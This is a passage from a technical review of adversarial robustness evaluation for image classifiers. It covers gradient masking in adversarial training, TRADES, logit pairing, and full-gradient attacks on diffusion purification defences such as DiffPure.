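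A third version, trained on single-step FGSM examples, had an accuracy of 90.3% on clean images, 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. A plot using only FGSM would have made the defence look almost perfect. Researchers had already encountered this problem on ImageNet in 2016.

### Inception v3 trained on one-step attacks

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin's group trained Inception v3 on batches of 16 clean and 16 attacked images. Their attack took one step towards the class that the network considered least likely, $y_{LL}$:

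$$x^{adv} = x - \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})).$$

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" drew the perturbation budget ε at random for each training image, up to 16 pixel levels, because networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that ε. That failure suggested the robustness was not real, since a network that resists all perturbations of up to 16 levels must also resist those of up to 8.

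The table gives top-1 accuracy under the one-step attack and an iterative version of it. The clean accuracies differ slightly because the group evaluated the networks at different points in training.

| Attack | Training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Standard | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One step | Adversarial | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
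| Iterative | Standard | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative | Adversarial | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

At a budget of 8 levels, adversarial training raised accuracy by 47 points against the one-step attack and by about one point against the iterative attack. Accuracy under the one-step attack also rises between 2 and 8 levels, so the attack succeeded at the smaller budget and failed at the larger one on at least 500 of the 50,000 validation images.

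Under untargeted BIM at 16 levels, the adversarially trained network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one, at 23.2% compared with 25.9%. An evaluator using only that attack would have reported a robust accuracy of 23.2% for a network that the targeted attack reduced to 1.5%. An untargeted attacker has the easier goal, so the higher accuracy under untargeted BIM reflects a weak attack.

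The group also tried training on iterative attacks but saw no benefit, and suggested that a benefit might require much larger models. Doubling the usual number of filters in each layer did help against one-step attacks, bringing accuracy under those attacks close to clean accuracy.

### Label leaking

When the group trained and tested Inception v3 with FGSM instead, the network did better on attacked images than on clean ones. Its top-1 accuracy was 76.6% on clean images, 86.2% on images attacked at 2 levels and 88.7% at 8 levels. True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so these figures come from a faulty attack. At 8 levels, FGSM must have turned at least 12.1% of the validation images, about 6,000, from wrong answers into right ones.

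*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* defines label leaking as a network correctly classifying an attacked image made with the true label but misclassifying the corresponding image made without it. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation carries information about that label. The perturbation is also simple and predictable, since it always comes from a single signed gradient step. A network that sees millions of such images in training can learn to infer the label from the perturbation.

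Label leaking disappeared with iterative attacks and with one-step attacks that don't use the true label. "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" recommends replacing the true label with the network's own prediction when testing. It also reports that the adversarially trained MNIST classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues leaked only 79 labels out of 10,000 at ε = 0.3. These were far too few to outweigh the errors the attack caused, which explains why nobody had noticed the problem earlier.

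*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes part of this explanation because it reports the same effect with attacks that never use the true label. It compared the gradients on clean and attacked images and found a slightly negative correlation for ε between about 1 and 3. If the gradient reverses that quickly, a step that should raise the loss can lower it. On this account, training has made the gradient at the clean image misleading, so the effect doesn't require the label to leak. Both mechanisms may operate in the same network, but only the misleading gradient can explain why attacks without the true label also fail.

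### How one-step training masks gradients

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained why training would produce misleading gradients. One-step training minimises the loss at the single point that the attack returns. A network can make this loss small by resisting every allowed change. It can also do so by bending its loss surface near each image so that the attack returns a harmless point:

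$$L(\theta, x^{adv}_{FGSM}, y) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

The training objective can't distinguish the two solutions, because the network's weights determine both how it classifies attacked images and which attacked images it trains on.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on the adversarially trained Inception v3 from 2016, using the loss from an iterative attack as an estimate of the maximum. The one-step attack reached 19% of that loss on an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained one. The average cosine similarity between the one-step and iterative perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. Yet the gradient had not vanished, since its average norm was 0.17 in the adversarially trained network and 0.10 in the ordinary one. This kind of masking therefore differs from softmax saturation, because the gradient is large enough to compute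 accurately but points in a direction that is unhelpful to the attack.

They then designed an attack to get around the bent region. It uses half the budget for a step with random signs and the other half for an ordinary gradient step from the new position. The table shows their error rates converted to accuracy at ε = 16/256.

| Attack | Standard Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
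|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 30.4% | 73.4% |
| Random step, then gradient step | 20.0% | 35.2% |
| Two gradient steps | 13.7% | 41.7% |

Adding the random step cut the adversarially trained network's accuracy by more than half, although the attack still used only one gradient. On that network, the attack also lowered accuracy more than two gradient steps did, so the gradient at the original image gave a worse direction for the first step than random signs. On the ordinary network, a gradient step was more effective than a random one as the first step.

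Attacks transferred from other networks support the same conclusion. One-step attacks computed on an undefended Inception v4 reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 63.7%, compared with 73.4% for one-step attacks that used its own gradients. Attacks computed on the adversarially trained network were also weak against the standard Inception v3, which scored 63.6% on them and 56.2% on those from Inception v4. Training had taught the network to withstand the attack, but it had also made attacks computed on that network weaker in general.

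Adding the random step to training didn't solve the problem. An MNIST network trained this way scored over 90% against the new attack but only 18.0% against 20 steps of PGD. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) describes networks trained on single-step attacks as pseudo-robust. It proposes three penalties to prevent the masking, and reports robustness to single-step and multi-step attacks with less computation than PGD training.

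### Ensemble adversarial training

If the network can weaken the attacks it trains on, one remedy is to take some of them from networks it can't influence. In ensemble adversarial training, half the images in each batch are attacked, and the source of the attacks alternates between the network in training and several fixed, pre-trained ones. Tramèr and colleagues tested the result with 20 attacks transferred from networks they hadn't used in training. The last column gives each network's accuracy under the attack that lowered it most.

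| Inception v3 training | Clean | White-box, one step | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
| One-step adversarial | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
| Ensemble, two fixed networks | 76.4% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Ensemble, three fixed networks | 75.8% | 56.7% | 66.6% |

Ensemble training slightly reduced accuracy on clean images and against white-box one-step attacks, but increased resistance to transferred ones. The gradients also became more informative. The ratio of one-step to iterative loss rose from 7% to 13% with two fixed networks and to 18% with three, and two gradient steps again beat the random step.

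None of this protected the network from a white-box attacker. Under iterative attacks, its error rates were similar to those of the 2016 network, whose accuracy at 16 levels was 1.5%. Removing gradient masking brings the measured curve closer to the true one, but the true curve may not change.

A larger network with ensemble training won the first round of a 2017 competition, ahead of 69 other submissions, with 95.3% accuracy on attacked images and 97.9% on clean ones. The attackers had no access to the defences, so the score measured only black-box robustness. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, later found a stronger transferred attack by computing it on a network trained against multi-step attacks. It reduced the accuracy of the Inception v3 with ensemble training from 66.6% to 47.1%.

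### PGD training and the curve past its training budget

Mądry and colleagues proposed a more direct remedy, training on an attack strong enough to come close to the inner maximum. To check that PGD was strong enough, they restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The runs ended in different places but with similar losses and no high outliers. The team conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would find much better maxima. The experiment supports this for PGD itself, but repeated runs of one attack can't rule out a maximum that PGD consistently misses.

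The tests with progressively stronger attacks are more convincing. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, the PGD-trained network scored 98.8% on clean digits, 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD, and 45.8% under 20. From the weakest attack to the strongest, accuracy fell by about 6 points on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10, whereas the FGSM-trained network fell from 95% to zero when the attack changed to PGD. PGD training does not appear to exaggerate robustness as much, though the drop from 7 to 20 steps on CIFAR-10 suggests that 45.8% is still somewhat high.

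Making the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's layers ten times wider raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%, which recovered much of the accuracy lost to adversarial training. Accuracy under 20-step PGD at the training budget rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%. Very small networks trained on PGD examples failed to learn and gave every image the same label.

Mądry and colleagues also attacked the trained networks at budgets other than the one used in training. Accuracy at smaller budgets was at least as high as at the training budget, as expected. On MNIST, accuracy fell sharply just above the training budget of 0.3.

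The weights of the MNIST network suggest a reason for the sharp drop. Its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight, so each filter computed

$$\text{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta),$$

which is zero until the pixel value x passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.4. A black pixel then has no effect on the next layer after a change of 0.3, or even 0.39, but at 0.41 every black pixel can start to contribute. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so this one trick protects almost the whole image up to a certain budget and stops working everywhere at about the same point. CIFAR-10 photographs contain many intermediate values, and a threshold can't protect those.

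This makes MNIST a poor guide to other images. Tramèr and colleagues report that rounding each MNIST pixel to black or white gives similar robustness without adversarial training. But when Mądry and colleagues tried to build the learned features into a network by hand, PGD fooled it on every test image. The thresholds evidently help, but the later layers must use them properly.

Training with a larger ε is not enough on its own to extend the protected range. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) retrained the MNIST network at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0 and concluded that training did not work above 0.3. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) found a similar limit of about 0.35, above which the training loss did not fall.

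At budgets of 0.5 and above, failure is inevitable because the attacker can turn every digit uniformly grey. Just above 0.35, the optimisation may be the cause instead. The 2020 paper treats the failure there as an optimisation problem, and proposes taking an already trained network and training it for five more epochs at the larger budget.

Robustness is harder to judge in a norm that was not used in training. Mądry and colleagues attacked the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network in ℓ2 and found that accuracy was still quite good at ε = 4.5, where the changes can confuse even people. That curve may be far too high, because a pixel below a filter's threshold passes no gradient through that filter, and ℓ2 PGD moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient. The thresholds that protect the network in ℓ∞ can therefore prevent the attack from finding useful ℓ2 changes.

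### TRADES and the price in clean accuracy

PGD training doesn't let the designer choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made this choice explicit by splitting the error under attack into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{rob} = \mathcal{R}_{nat} + \mathcal{R}_{bdy}.$$

The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{nat}$ is the share of clean images that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{bdy}$ is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. On an accuracy-versus-budget curve, the natural error is the gap between 100% and the start of the curve, and the boundary error is how far the curve drops between 0 and ε. For the wide CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, the measured errors are:

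| Training | Natural error | Boundary error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.8% | 91.7% | 96.5% |
| PGD | 12.7% | 41.5% | 54.2% |

Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the training loss. For two classes, with labels Y = ±1 and a classifier that predicts the sign of a score f, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \phi\big(f(X)Y\big) + \max_{\|X' - X\| \le \epsilon} \phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big) \right],$$

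where φ is a loss that falls as its argument rises. The first term asks for the right answer on the clean image. The second asks for the same answer on the clean image X and the attacked image X', whether or not that answer is right. It pushes the boundary away from the data without using the label.

The parameter λ sets the balance between clean accuracy and stable predictions under attack. With the logistic loss $\phi(a) = \log_2(1 + e^{-a})$, an image of class +1 that scores 2 when clean and −0.5 under attack has a first term of 0.18 for any λ. The second term is 1.15 at λ = 5, 1.89 at λ = 1 and 3.07 at λ = 0.5. A smaller λ therefore increases the penalty for a prediction that changes under attack, and training sacrifices more clean accuracy to reduce it.

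Zhang and colleagues constructed a dataset to show that the two aims can conflict. Its points lie on a line from 0 to 1, with the classes alternating in strips of width ε. A classifier that learns every strip makes no errors on clean data, but its robust accuracy is zero because an attacker with budget ε can move any point into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that labels every point "positive" scores 50% with or without an attack, because its output never changes.

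At smaller budgets, the accurate classifier does better. If the strips have width w, the distances from the points to the nearest boundary are spread evenly between 0 and w/2, except in the two end strips. The accurate classifier's curve then falls in a straight line from 100% at a budget of zero to 0% at w/2. It crosses the constant classifier's 50% line at w/4, and beyond that budget the constant classifier does better.

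The example shows that a conflict is possible, but its strips are narrow enough for the attacker to move a point from one class into the other. On CIFAR-10, even the closest images with different labels are much more than 16/255 apart in ℓ∞, so changing each by up to 8/255 cannot make them identical. The clean accuracy lost at 8/255 is therefore probably due more to the network, the training method and the amount of data than to any overlap between the classes.

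Zhang and colleagues report a robust accuracy of about 57% for TRADES, while earlier defences reached at most about 47% in the same white-box setting. The 57% figure is probably too high, since AutoAttack later lowered nearly all the published results it was run on. An entry based on TRADES also won a 2018 robustness competition with roughly 2,000 submissions, beating the runner-up by 11.41% in mean ℓ2 distance. Mean minimum distance is the area under the accuracy-versus-budget curve, so that result reflects performance across budgets, but only against the attacks used in the competition.

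### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan and colleagues were the first to scale PGD training to ImageNet. Training Inception v3 took about six days on 53 workers, three of them backups, with one graphics card each. The trained network reached a white-box top-1 accuracy of only 3.9% at budgets of up to 16/255, compared with 1.5% for the network from 2016.

They then added a penalty for any difference between a network's logits on a clean image x and on its attacked version $\tilde{x}$:

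$$J + \lambda \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left\| f(x_i) - f(\tilde{x}_i) \right\|_2^2,$$

where J is the usual adversarial training loss and m the number of image pairs in the batch. Ordinary adversarial training gives both images the same label, but nothing tells the network that they are almost the same picture. With this adversarial logit pairing, accuracy jumped to 27.9%.

The attacks behind that figure all aimed at a particular wrong class, and the longest took only 10 steps of at most 2/255 each. They could therefore move a pixel value by at most 20/255, too little to cross the permitted range of 32/255. On MNIST, where the attack took 40 steps, logit pairing gained only 3.2 points over PGD training.

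Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested an ImageNet network released by the method's inventors. Raising the number of PGD steps in the released evaluation code from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. They then ran their own PGD for up to 1,000 steps.

| Test at ε = 16/255 | Network | Longest attack | Accuracy |
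|---|---|---|---|
| Kannan and colleagues, targeted | Inception v3 | 10 steps | 27.9% |
| Engstrom and colleagues, targeted | Released ResNet | 1,000 steps | 0.6% |
| Engstrom and colleagues, untargeted | Released ResNet | 1,000 steps | 0.1% |

The targeted attack produced the chosen wrong class on 98.6% of images. An ordinary network also had roughly 0% accuracy at this budget, so the defence gained nothing there. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images and found that logit pairing sometimes made the loss lower and bumpier close to the original image. PGD needed more steps to get through this region but still found a misclassified image. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) gives the same diagnosis.

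The training objective allows this outcome. The pairing penalty is small whenever the training attack barely moves the logits, whether because the network is robust or because the attack is weak. One-step training has the same loophole. Engstrom and colleagues also note that the inventors of logit pairing departed from the min-max problem that PGD training approximates, by training on targeted attacks and keeping a loss on clean images.

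The inventors accepted the finding but said that their published figures came from other, unreleased models. The re-test therefore shows that the released network is not robust, but it does not refute the published 27.9%. It still leaves little reason to believe that figure, since the original attacks were shorter than the 20-step setting that had already proved too weak on the released model.

### Larger models and newer architectures

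By 2023, adversarially trained ImageNet networks had reached much higher accuracy at a smaller budget. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) report more than 60% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for an adversarially trained Swin Transformer, a vision transformer that processes an image at several scales. They described their results as a new state of the art. Comparing this figure with the 3.9% from 2018 exaggerates the progress, because the earlier test allowed changes four times as large.

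Transformers benefited more from adversarial training than convolutional networks did. Liu and colleagues attribute the Swin Transformer's advantage to its combination of multi-scale design and self-attention, which lets training concentrate on features of the whole image. They also found that adversarially trained models rely more on shapes and coarse patterns than ordinary models do. Because these observations come from finished models that differ in several ways, they are weaker evidence for the cause of the gain than for its size.

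A network already trained on a larger dataset was a better starting point for adversarial training than random weights, and it made the training faster. Most of the other techniques that Liu and colleagues examined, such as data augmentation and weight averaging, were ways to prevent overfitting, which they describe as a severe problem in adversarial training.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unperturbed images, where the curve starts. For a given architecture, it also reduced accuracy on most of the test sets with natural or synthetic shifts, which include unusual viewpoints, artistic renderings and image corruptions. A network can therefore become less reliable on unfamiliar, unattacked images even as it becomes more resistant to worst-case pixel changes.

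A high score at the reference budget may not carry over to other budgets or norms. In 2026 tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Scionis and colleagues found that moving ε beyond the reference value changed the rank of nearly every defence. They also warn that a model that withstands small changes spread over the whole image may be much weaker against larger changes to a few pixels, which the standard benchmarks don't test.

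## Experiments on purification defences, with partial and with full gradients

Adversarial training prepares a network for one norm and one budget, whereas a purifier usually learns from clean images alone, and its designers hope it will remove any small change, whatever the norm. This has proved hard to test: for one diffusion purifier on CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, measured robust accuracy ranges from about 42% to 92%, mostly because the attacks compute the gradient differently.

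### From JPEG compression to diffusion models

The simplest purifiers are ordinary image operations, such as JPEG compression. JPEG converts each small block of an image into frequency coefficients and rounds every coefficient to a multiple of some step size. The rounding removes many faint changes. If the step is 16, coefficients of 100 and 103 both become 96. But 105 becomes 112, so an attacker who can raise a coefficient from 100 to 105 changes the output by 16.

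A learned denoiser does something similar with a neural network trained on pairs of noisy and clean images. Later purifiers use generative models, which learn what natural images look like. PixelDefend adjusts the input's pixels to increase the probability that its generative model assigns to the image. Defense-GAN uses a generator network that turns random vectors into images. It searches for the vector whose image is closest to the input and passes that image to the classifier.

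DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues published in 2022, first adds noise to the image and then runs a diffusion model backwards to remove it. After t steps of adding noise, the image x has become

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, z,$$

where z is random Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a common schedule for $\bar\alpha_t$. On that schedule, 100 steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 41 pixel levels, which is large compared with an adversarial change of at most 8. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step and fills in details typical of its training images.

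Nie and colleagues proved that the noisy versions of clean and attacked images become more alike as the noise grows. *NADD* points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee the purified image keeps its class, because enough noise hides the object as well as the attack. When Lee and Kim raised the number of noising steps from 30 to 300, clean accuracy fell throughout, but robust accuracy rose at first.

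### What an attack on the classifier alone misses

*PurSAMERE* shows how much the choice of target can affect accuracy. Its purifier searches near the input for an image that a score model, the core of a diffusion model, can reconstruct well from noisy copies. The purification radius limits the ℓ2 distance it can search. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under two attacks, each using 20 steps of PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

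| Purification radius | Clean | Attack on the classifier only | Attack on the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18% | 87.88% | 48.17% |
| 2.5 | 88.45% | 86.73% | 63.35% |
| 3 | 85.68% | 84.17% | 69.08% |

At the smallest radius, the classifier-only attack lowers accuracy by about 3 points and the attack on the whole system lowers it by 43. The three settings rank in opposite orders under the two attacks, so a designer who used the classifier-only attack to choose the radius would pick the least robust setting.

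The classifier-only attacker looks for changes to the image x that fool the classifier f. The defended system applies f to the purified image P(x), and purification removes most of those changes. Other changes survive purification, but this attacker has no gradient to find them with. The resulting accuracy-versus-budget curve is therefore too high, and it may stay nearly flat over budgets at which a better attack would succeed on most images.

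### BPDA: a stand-in for the missing derivative

To attack the whole system, PGD needs the gradient of L(f(P(x)), y) with respect to x. It cannot use this gradient directly because of rounding. The rounded coefficient stays at 96 while the original moves from 100 to 103, so its derivative is zero, and so is the gradient at the pixels.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) to deal with such steps. The attacker first runs the real purifier to get u = P(x) and computes the classifier's gradient there, $v = \nabla_u L(f(u), y)$. The chain rule would now multiply v by the transposed Jacobian of P. BPDA uses the Jacobian of a smooth function h that behaves roughly like P:

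$$\nabla_x L(f(P(x)), y) \approx J_h(x)^\top v .$$

A purifier's output should look like its input, so the usual choice is h(x) = x. The Jacobian is then the identity matrix, and the estimate is v. Unlike in the classifier-only attack, the attacker still runs the purifier at every step and takes the classifier's gradient at the purified image.

If P does have a useful Jacobian $J_P$, a small step αv changes the true loss by about $\alpha v^\top J_P v$. The step raises the loss as long as this product is positive, but it may use much of the budget on changes that the purifier removes. Suppose the input has only two values and v is (3, 1), and the purifier passes on 1% of any change to the first value and all of any change to the second. The true gradient is then (0.03, 1). The identity stand-in steps along v, which mostly changes the first value, so an ℓ2 step of length 1 raises the loss by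 about 0.34. A step of the same length along the true gradient raises it by 1.00.

When BPDA fails to fool a purifier, the reason may be that the stand-in is poor.

### EOT: averaging over the purifier's random choices

Many purifiers draw fresh random numbers for every image. Let ω stand for those numbers and $P_\omega$ for the purifier that uses them. An attacker who doesn't know ω in advance wants a change that works on average, so the quantity to maximise is $\mathbb{E}_\omega[L(f(P_\omega(x)), y)]$. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, which gives expectation over transformation (EOT):

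$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_\omega \big[ L(f(P_\omega(x)), y) \big] \approx \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(f(P_{\omega_i}(x)), y).$$

The attacker runs the purifier k times at each attack step and averages the resulting gradients. If a gradient entry has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1 between runs, a single run gives the right sign about 58% of the time, and averaging 20 runs raises this to about 81%. ℓ∞ PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so averaging makes a large difference to the direction of its steps.

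BPDA and EOT solve separate problems, and an attacker can combine them by averaging BPDA gradient estimates over random samples. Taking more samples doesn't correct a poor BPDA approximation, because every estimate in the average uses the same approximation.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tried these methods on all nine defences without certificates that claimed white-box robustness at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the new attacks broke six of them completely and one partially. Because the team tested every such defence from one conference, the result is better evidence of how common the problem was than a test of one hand-picked defence.

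Two of the broken defences processed ImageNet photographs before classification, and the team attacked both with Inception v3 as the classifier. The first defence resized each image at random and padded it with zeros, and EOT alone was enough to break it. The second offered several transformations. BPDA with the identity was enough against JPEG compression and against reducing the number of colour levels. Rebuilding an image from patches of clean photographs is both random and non-differentiable, so the attack on it combined BPDA with EOT. Accuracy fell to 0% for both defences.

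PixelDefend kept 9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of about 8/255, a figure that *NADD* also lists. Defense-GAN did better, as the attack fooled it on only 45% of MNIST digits. This was partly because its generator reproduces images imperfectly, which also hinders the attack.

### One diffusion purifier under successive attacks

Diffusion purifiers have a usable derivative, but for years computing it took too much memory, because a purifier like DiffPure runs a large network about 100 times in a row. Lee and Kim report that most evaluators therefore treated BPDA as the strongest available attack.

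The table shows DiffPure's results on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Lee and Kim ran the 2023 re-test, and the 2026 re-test comes from *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*.

| Gradient method | Test | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | DiffPure's own report, 2022 | 70.64% |
| Adjoint | 2023 re-test | 74.38% |
| Surrogate | 2023 re-test | 46.84% |
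| DiffAttack | DiffAttack's own report, 2023 | 46.88% |
| BPDA | 2026 re-test | 86.08% |
| DiffAttack | 2026 re-test | 61.57% |
| Surrogate | 2026 re-test | 50.59% |
| Exact, with checkpointing | 2026 re-test | 42.75% |

DiffPure's adjoint method saves memory by keeping only the final image. It treats purification as a differential equation and solves a second equation in the opposite direction, which both reconstructs the earlier states and computes the gradient. The gradient is exact in theory, but a numerical solver takes finite steps, so the reconstructed states can drift from those the purifier passed through, and the gradient is then computed along a slightly different path.

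A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in many short steps or a few long ones. Lee and Kim's attack computes gradients through a surrogate purifier with few enough steps for ordinary backpropagation, then tests the resulting images on the full purifier. The surrogate's gradient is approximate, like the adjoint method's, but accuracy was 27.5 points lower under the surrogate attack.

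DiffAttack splits the purification into segments and recomputes them one at a time. It also adds a loss term that pushes the partly denoised images away from the noisy images the purifier produced earlier, when it added noise to the same attacked image. MEFA argues that with this term, the attack follows the gradient of a surrogate objective, and that DiffAttack still uses the adjoint method for purifiers like DiffPure.

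MEFA uses gradient checkpointing, an older technique for saving memory in training. Write the purifier's steps as $u_{k+1} = D_k(u_k, z_k)$, with $u_0 = x$ and random noise $z_k$. On the way forward, the attacker saves only each image $u_k$ and its noise. On the way back, the attacker reloads them, repeats that single step to rebuild the network's layers, and computes

$$g_k = \left( \frac{\partial D_k}{\partial u_k} \right)^{\!\top} g_{k+1}.$$

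The recursion starts from the classifier's gradient at the purified image and ends with $g_0$, the gradient at x. It must reuse the saved noise, because new noise would give the derivative of a different run. A CIFAR-10 image takes about 12 kilobytes, so even 1,500 saved images need less than 20 megabytes. In MEFA's tests, graphics card memory stayed constant and the running time doubled. The purifier ran for up to 1,500 steps, but standard backpropagation ran out of memory beyond 150. Where both could be computed, the checkpointed gradients matched the ordinary ones to within about one part in a million.

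### How much of the drop comes from the gradient

The figures of 70.64%, 46.88% and 42.75% come from different tests, so the decline can't be attributed to stronger attacks alone. DiffPure's report used AutoAttack. MEFA ran 100 steps of APGD with 20 random runs per gradient on 510 images, then purified each attacked image 50 times to score it. With one purification per image, MEFA's result is 45.69%, about one point below DiffAttack's reported 46.88%.

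That one-point difference could easily be due to chance. DiffAttack reports a clean accuracy of 87.50% and a robust accuracy of 46.88%. Both are multiples of 1/64, as are its two figures for another purifier, so its sample may have been as small as 64 images. A result near 47% on 64 images has a standard error of about 6 points.

The 2026 re-test rows are better evidence because they use the same 510 images and the same scoring. There, exact gradients left accuracy 18.8 points lower than DiffAttack did and about 8 points lower than the surrogate did. The 18.8-point gap is too large to be sampling error, but MEFA's inventors ran the rival attacks themselves and may have tuned them less carefully than their own. They also ran the adjoint attack on a small set of images, where it lowered accuracy only from 93.33% to 91.67%.

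The surrogate had already removed most of the apparent robustness by 2023, and it takes much less computing time. MEFA reports about 4 minutes per image for the surrogate, 18 for exact gradients and 23 for the adjoint method. An evaluator with little computing time would do well to start with the surrogate, since the adjoint method is slower and weaker.

On ImageNet, at 4/255 in ℓ∞, MEFA's attack with exact gradients reduced accuracy to 22% with a ResNet-50 classifier and 34% with a wider network. DiffPure had reported 40.93% and 44.39%. MEFA tested only 100 images, so its results are uncertain by about 8 points either way for ResNet-50 and about 9 for the wider network. The drop from DiffPure's figures is clear for ResNet-50 but less certain for the wider network.

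### The same error in other purifiers

Lee and Kim found the same problem in other purifiers. GDMP, another diffusion purifier, had 75.59% accuracy under BPDA and 24.06% under the surrogate. DISCO, which rebuilds images with a different kind of network, fell from 47.18% to 0% under direct gradients.

They tested SODEF, a defence built around a differential equation, on a classifier that had 53.69% accuracy under AutoAttack without it. With SODEF, accuracy was 57.76% when the attack used adjoint gradients and 49.28% when it used full gradients. The adjoint result alone would therefore suggest an improvement of about 4 points, although SODEF actually reduced accuracy by at least 4 points on this test.

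The measured accuracy depends on the attack algorithm as well as the gradient. Against DiffPure with surrogate gradients, AutoAttack left 63.60% accuracy and PGD with EOT left 46.84%. AutoAttack is usually stronger than PGD on an ordinary network. One plausible reason for the reversal is that AutoAttack's APGD returns to the best point it has found, and with a random defence that point may have scored well only by chance. Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT for diffusion purifiers, with gradients through the full process if memory allows and through the surrogate if it doesn't.

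### One purification or fifty

With a random purifier, a system can classify the same image differently from run to run, so its robust accuracy depends on how the evaluator scores it. Suppose the system classifies an attacked image correctly in 70% of runs. With one purification, that image adds 0.7 to the expected number of correct answers. If the system instead takes a majority vote over 50 runs, it classifies the image correctly more than 99% of the time. The same vote is almost never correct on an image that the system classifies correctly in only 30% of runs.

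Averaging can therefore move the measured accuracy in either direction. MEFA averages the classifier's outputs over its 50 runs, which has a similar effect to voting. Under PGD on DiffPure, averaging lowered accuracy from 43.53% to 41.76% at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and raised it from 70.00% to 77.65% at 0.5 in ℓ2. Presumably most runs misclassified the typical borderline image in the ℓ∞ test but classified it correctly in the ℓ2 test. Clean accuracy rose by about 4 points in both. Strictly speaking, averaging over 50 purifications is a different defence, and it needs 50 times the computation for each answer.

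How an evaluator counts successes can have a larger effect. A PGD run with 100 steps produces 100 candidate images, and some evaluations stop at the first one the system gets wrong. If the system had an independent 5% chance of error on each candidate, at least one error would occur in 99.4% of runs, even if the attack achieved nothing. MEFA found that the loss at the first error was much lower than at later steps, so these early successes are often luck. It saves the attacked images and purifies them again with new random numbers. When it re-scored DiffAttack's images this way, accuracy was 55.49% with one purification and 61.57% with 50, compared with the 46.88% DiffAttack reported.

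Luck can matter, because a real attacker may be able to submit the same image many times. In that case, the evaluator should fix the number of attempts in advance and test each clean image the same number of times, counting any misclassification as a failure.

Some tests also give the attacker the defence's random numbers, which makes the defence deterministic and EOT unnecessary. *PurSAMERE* cites a result in which a diffusion purifier kept only 16.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in this setting. This figure is pessimistic for normal use, where the defence draws fresh numbers for each image and the attacker doesn't know them, but it shows how much of the purifier's resistance depended on the attacker's uncertainty.

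### Small test sets

Full-gradient attacks are so slow that evaluators use small samples. One of MEFA's experiments on DiffPure took nine days on four workstations. For N images and a robust accuracy of p, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1 - p)}{N}},$$

which is 2.2 points for 512 images at 50%. A 95% interval is therefore about ±4 points.

Repeating the test on the same images doesn't narrow this interval. Lee and Kim report 46.84 ± 1.44% for DiffPure, where 1.44 is the standard deviation over five runs on a fixed set of 512 images. This deviation reflects the randomness of the attack and the purifier, but not the choice of images.

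MEFA shows how much the choice of images can matter. It tested DiffPure three times on the same 60 images. With 50 purifications per image, the three runs gave similar results of 55.00%, 56.67% and 58.33%. The same kind of attack on 510 images gave 41.76%. If the settings were otherwise equal, the 60 images happened to be easier for the defence by about 15 points.

### An energy-based purifier and a correct gradient that doesn't help

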